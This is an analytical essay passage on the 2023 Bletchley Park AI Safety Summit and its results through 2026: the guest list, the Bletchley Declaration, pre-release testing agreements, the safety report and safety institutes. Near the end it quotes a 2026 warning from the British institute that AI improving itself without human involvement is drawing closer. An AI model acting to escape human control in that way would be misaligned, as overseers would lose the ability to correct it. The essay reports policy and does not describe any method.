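The White House note said that many people in the debate wanted governments to have "an overriding focus" on catastrophic threats, and that Harris would use her time in Britain to draw attention to present harms as well. It did not name Sunak, but readers could easily take him to be one of those people. At Bletchley Park, Harris told reporters that part of the American role had been "to require" some appreciation of the full spectrum of risks, which seemed to imply that the other governments had needed persuading.

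Most of them had already accepted the point, at least officially. The UK Government's programme, published two weeks before the speech, devoted one of the four roundtables on risk to election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality. Sunak had said on 26 October that his institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. On the day Harris spoke, that roundtable reached a very similar conclusion to hers and also used the word "existential". According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), its members called the societal risks of frontier AI "an existential threat to democracy", human rights and fairness.

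Harris's speech differed from the summit mostly in emphasis. Three of the four risk roundtables dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, while Harris spent more of her speech on harms that were already happening. She also covered a wider range of technology. Her examples of facial recognition and an algorithm that decides on healthcare cover fell outside the summit's subject, because neither has to be frontier AI. She took the same message to Bletchley Park the next day. The White House told Green that she would press it on the other leaders in the first session and on the companies in the second.

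Harris disagreed with Sunak more sharply about regulation. Sunak had said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Harris said that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing and the stability of democracies, and she called for legislation. Neither government had a bill ready. But Harris was disagreeing with the host's policy rather than with the summit. The summit's roundtable on national policymaking concluded that regulation and innovation should "go hand in hand", which is closer to her position than to Sunak's.

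## Whether the guest list measured the summit's weight

Sunak's guest list made news because of what people took it to show, namely that a meeting most G7 leaders had skipped could not matter much. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Leaders attend the meetings they think important.
2. A summit achieves much only if leaders attend it.
3. Few G7 leaders came to Bletchley Park.
4. The summit therefore carried little weight.

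No newspaper stated the argument so bluntly, but Bloomberg came close when it wrote that the lack of top leaders "dents the profile of the event". The third step is largely true, since only Meloni and von der Leyen made the trip, so the argument depends on the first two, which are separate claims. If the first is right, leaders stayed away because they had judged the summit minor. If the second is right, nobody could agree anything worthwhile without leaders in the room.

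The first claim is weak because leaders can't attend every meeting they think important, so an absence doesn't show that a leader thought a meeting unimportant. A leader's opinion of a summit before it happens is also only a forecast of how important it will be.

The second claim is harder to dismiss. A head of government can overrule a reluctant ministry or trade a concession on AI for something unrelated, which an industry minister usually can't do. Officials also work harder on a meeting their leader will attend, because they don't want the leader to leave without a result.

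Anand Menon's remark before the summit that "it does matter who turns up" is the best-known statement of the case that the guest list measured the summit's weight. But in his next sentences, which Bloomberg also printed, he said that the decisions on global approaches to AI would come in meetings with the United States and the EU, because Britain was not a big enough market to have that kind of clout on its own. On Menon's account, a full set of G7 leaders would have helped Sunak look like a world leader, which was Menon's first concern, but the size of the British market would still have limited the summit's influence.

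*The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reaches the newspapers' conclusion without relying on the guest list. It accepts that many important players attended, and calls it a good omen that Gina Raimondo shared a stage with Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science. It criticises the content of the Bletchley Declaration, which it describes as "a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes" and no advance on the AI ethics recommendation that all 193 UNESCO members had adopted in 2021. It also argues that Britain had little influence in Washington, Brussels or Asia. If these criticisms are right, the summit was weak for reasons other than the leaders' absence.

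### A conference called a summit

Ciaran Martin, the former cyber security chief who attended the first day, thought much of the disappointment came from the event's name. In his Blavatnik School of Government essay, he wrote that to Europeans a "summit" suggests exhausted leaders arguing over a text until four in the morning and emerging with something legally binding. Bletchley "was more a conference than a summit". A conference needs people who know the subject and can carry on the work afterwards, and by that standard he thought the guest list was good, though too small. He gave most credit to the decision to invite China.

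This distinction doesn't fully excuse Sunak. He chose the word "summit", and his government had told parliament to expect world leaders. But even if he oversold the event, it may still have achieved what a conference can.

The timetable supports Martin. Bloomberg saw a draft of the communiqué in October and reported that officials aimed to settle the wording by the 25th, a week before the summit. The draft already described AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", and the final text refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The countries agreed to the final text on the first day, when ministers were in charge. If Biden or Scholz had attended on the second day, they would have had nothing left to negotiate in the declaration. They might have pushed for a stronger text beforehand if they had planned to come, but nobody has produced evidence that a stronger one was available.

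Assessments soon after the summit were more favourable than the coverage before it. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, had called it risky and hastily organised. Afterwards, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, he judged that two weeks earlier its results would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes". But he thought other governments had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's hopes of leadership, and that British influence over AI might already have peaked. In The Independent's *Sunak risked looking like a doofus*, a columnist judged the summit by its guest list and thought Sunak had succeeded, writing that enough senior people had come "to make it count" and naming Harris and Wu.

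The most enthusiastic verdict on the summit deserves less weight. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) called it a "major diplomatic breakthrough". He was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank whose staff had advised the British organisers and lobbied for an expert panel and for testing before release, so he was partly assessing his own institution's work. He also wrongly wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed the commitment on testing. The UK government statement on testing names ten countries and the EU, and none of those four is among them.

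### What the governments agreed

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) supports much of the Lowy Institute's criticism. In it, the 28 countries and the EU "resolve" to intensify their cooperation on frontier AI, support an international network of safety research and keep up a global dialogue. Their agenda is to build shared evidence about the risks and develop policies to match, while "recognising our approaches may differ". They encourage developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but don't require it. The declaration contains no limits on training or releasing a model, no penalties, no budget and no new organisation. Its only dated item is that the signatories look forward to meeting again in 2024.

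Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* notes that binding regulation was not among the summit's aims, so none of this was a failure to reach a goal. The comparison with UNESCO also undersells the text a little. The signatories, which included both the United States and China, named misuse and loss of control as risks of the most capable models and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. New Zealand joined them in October 2024.

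The second agreement, reached on 2 November, was narrower. The ten countries and the EU, together with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of next-generation models before and after release. Governments would "plan", depending on their circumstances, to build up their own testing capacity, share results where they safely could and work towards common standards. Gill summarised this as an agreement "for developers to submit their models to testing", which is firmer than the text. The statement also gives each government a role mainly in testing models developed within its own borders, which left Britain dependent on the cooperation of American companies that answered to another government.

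The summit's third product was a review of the science. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it, and supplied the secretariat. Participating countries would nominate an advisory panel. The review was to summarise existing research on frontier AI without adding new research or making policy recommendations. Mexico was among the countries backing it, though it is not on the declaration's list.

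### The results three years on

Bengio's group met its first deadline. It published an interim edition in May 2024, before the next summit, with an expert panel drawn from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, according to the UK government. The first full edition, now called the *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025, and a second in February 2026. Governments have used the report. In a February 2025 statement to parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), British ministers cited its warning that risks could come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The series has outlasted the government that commissioned it, which is a real result, though it is hard to tell how much it has changed anyone's policy.

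The safety institutes have lasted too, under new names. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, renamed the British one the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. That June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

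Both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, but the American institute kept more of its old job than the announcement suggests. According to NIST (2025), it stayed inside NIST and remained the companies' main government contact for testing. NIST also records that, before the renaming, the two institutes had tested a model together before its release and the United States had hosted the first meeting of an international network of such bodies.

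Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that by November 2026 ten other countries had set up similar organisations, often with British help. They credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and report that several other national institutes use its testing software. They say its main weakness, which goes back to the wording of 2023, is that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

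That weakness showed in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them, according to Politico reports summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. In October, Reuters reported, citing the Telegraph, that Washington had withdrawn the request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

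This episode is a fair test of whether Biden's absence in 2023 mattered. The agreement failed briefly and, as one would expect from the newspapers' argument, the government that departed from it was one whose leader had stayed away. But the administration had changed by then, and it is hard to see why Donald Trump would have felt more bound by a voluntary statement if Biden had endorsed it in person. A treaty or a British law requiring access might have made a difference, but another leader's attendance would not have.

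The British institute's standing at home has grown. On 30 November 2026 it published a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham responded with a plan to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, aiming to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

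The most influential thing associated with the summit is probably the UK's AI Safety Institute. Sunak had announced it before the summit and didn't need any foreign leader's consent to create it. Critics can therefore argue that the summit deserves little credit for the institute, while defenders can argue that the absent leaders could not have added much.

Gill (2023) wrote in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* that the gamble would have succeeded if, "in three years' time", Britain was at the forefront of an international network and secretariat, modelled on the UN's climate science panel, that set the global agenda on AI. The three years ended in October 2026, and the gamble has about half succeeded. The scientific report exists, and Britain has a respected testing body that other countries have copied. But a British prime minister is still asking other governments to agree on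 basic guardrails, and in September a request from Washington was enough to shut his testers out. Who attended in 2023 has little to do with either the successes or the failures.

### Attendance at later meetings

Britain had hoped for two summits a year, according to Bloomberg. After Bletchley they took place less often, in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. If attendance were a good measure of a summit's weight, the better-attended ones should have achieved more.

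South Korea and Britain held the leaders' session of the Seoul summit online, and G7 participation was wide. Trudeau, who had stayed in Canada during Bletchley, joined by video. His interest in AI may have grown in the half year between the summits, but attending had certainly become easier, since it took a video call instead of a transatlantic flight. That can't be the whole explanation, because leaders could have joined Bletchley by video too. Perhaps they are more willing to do so when everyone else is also on video. The best-known result of Seoul was a set of voluntary safety commitments from sixteen AI companies, which the companies could have made without any head of government present.

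The 2025 Paris summit drew more visiting G7 leaders in person than Bletchley had. Macron was now the host, and Scholz, Trudeau and von der Leyen all came. The summit also ended in a more public disagreement, with Britain and the United States refusing to sign the final declaration. The United States sent its vice president to both summits, Harris in 2023 and JD Vance in 2025, but signed only the first declaration because the administration's policy had changed.

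The British case fits the newspapers' argument better. Keir Starmer, Sunak's successor, missed the Paris summit, and his government then declined to sign the text, saying it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. But Starmer could have stayed away and still sent a minister to sign, as Scholz and Trudeau in effect did at Bletchley, or gone to Paris and refused in person.

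Macron had not made the short trip to England but flew to India for the New Delhi summit, so distance plainly didn't decide whether he attended. He owed Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, a return visit because they had co-chaired the Paris summit, and he had other business to do with India. His two choices look more like ordinary diplomacy, in which leaders go where they have several reasons to be, than a change of heart about AI.

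The G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of AI companies at their summit in Evian, France, in June 2026. This was close to the gathering that reporters had wanted to see at Bletchley Park, and it took almost no extra effort from the leaders because they were already there. Its effect is hard to judge from the outside. Five months later, Burnham was still calling for the kind of international agreement that such a gathering might have been expected to start.

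Five meetings are too few to estimate how much attendance matters on average, particularly as the hosts, formats and governments changed each time and AI advanced a great deal. But a few cases can still disprove a general claim. With few G7 leaders present, Bletchley produced a lasting scientific report and a declaration that China signed, so such modest results don't require leaders to attend. More of them went to Paris, yet Britain and the United States did not sign the declaration there, so leaders' attendance isn't enough to secure broad agreement. The cases don't show whether leaders are necessary for something more ambitious, such as binding rules on testing, because none of these meetings produced any.
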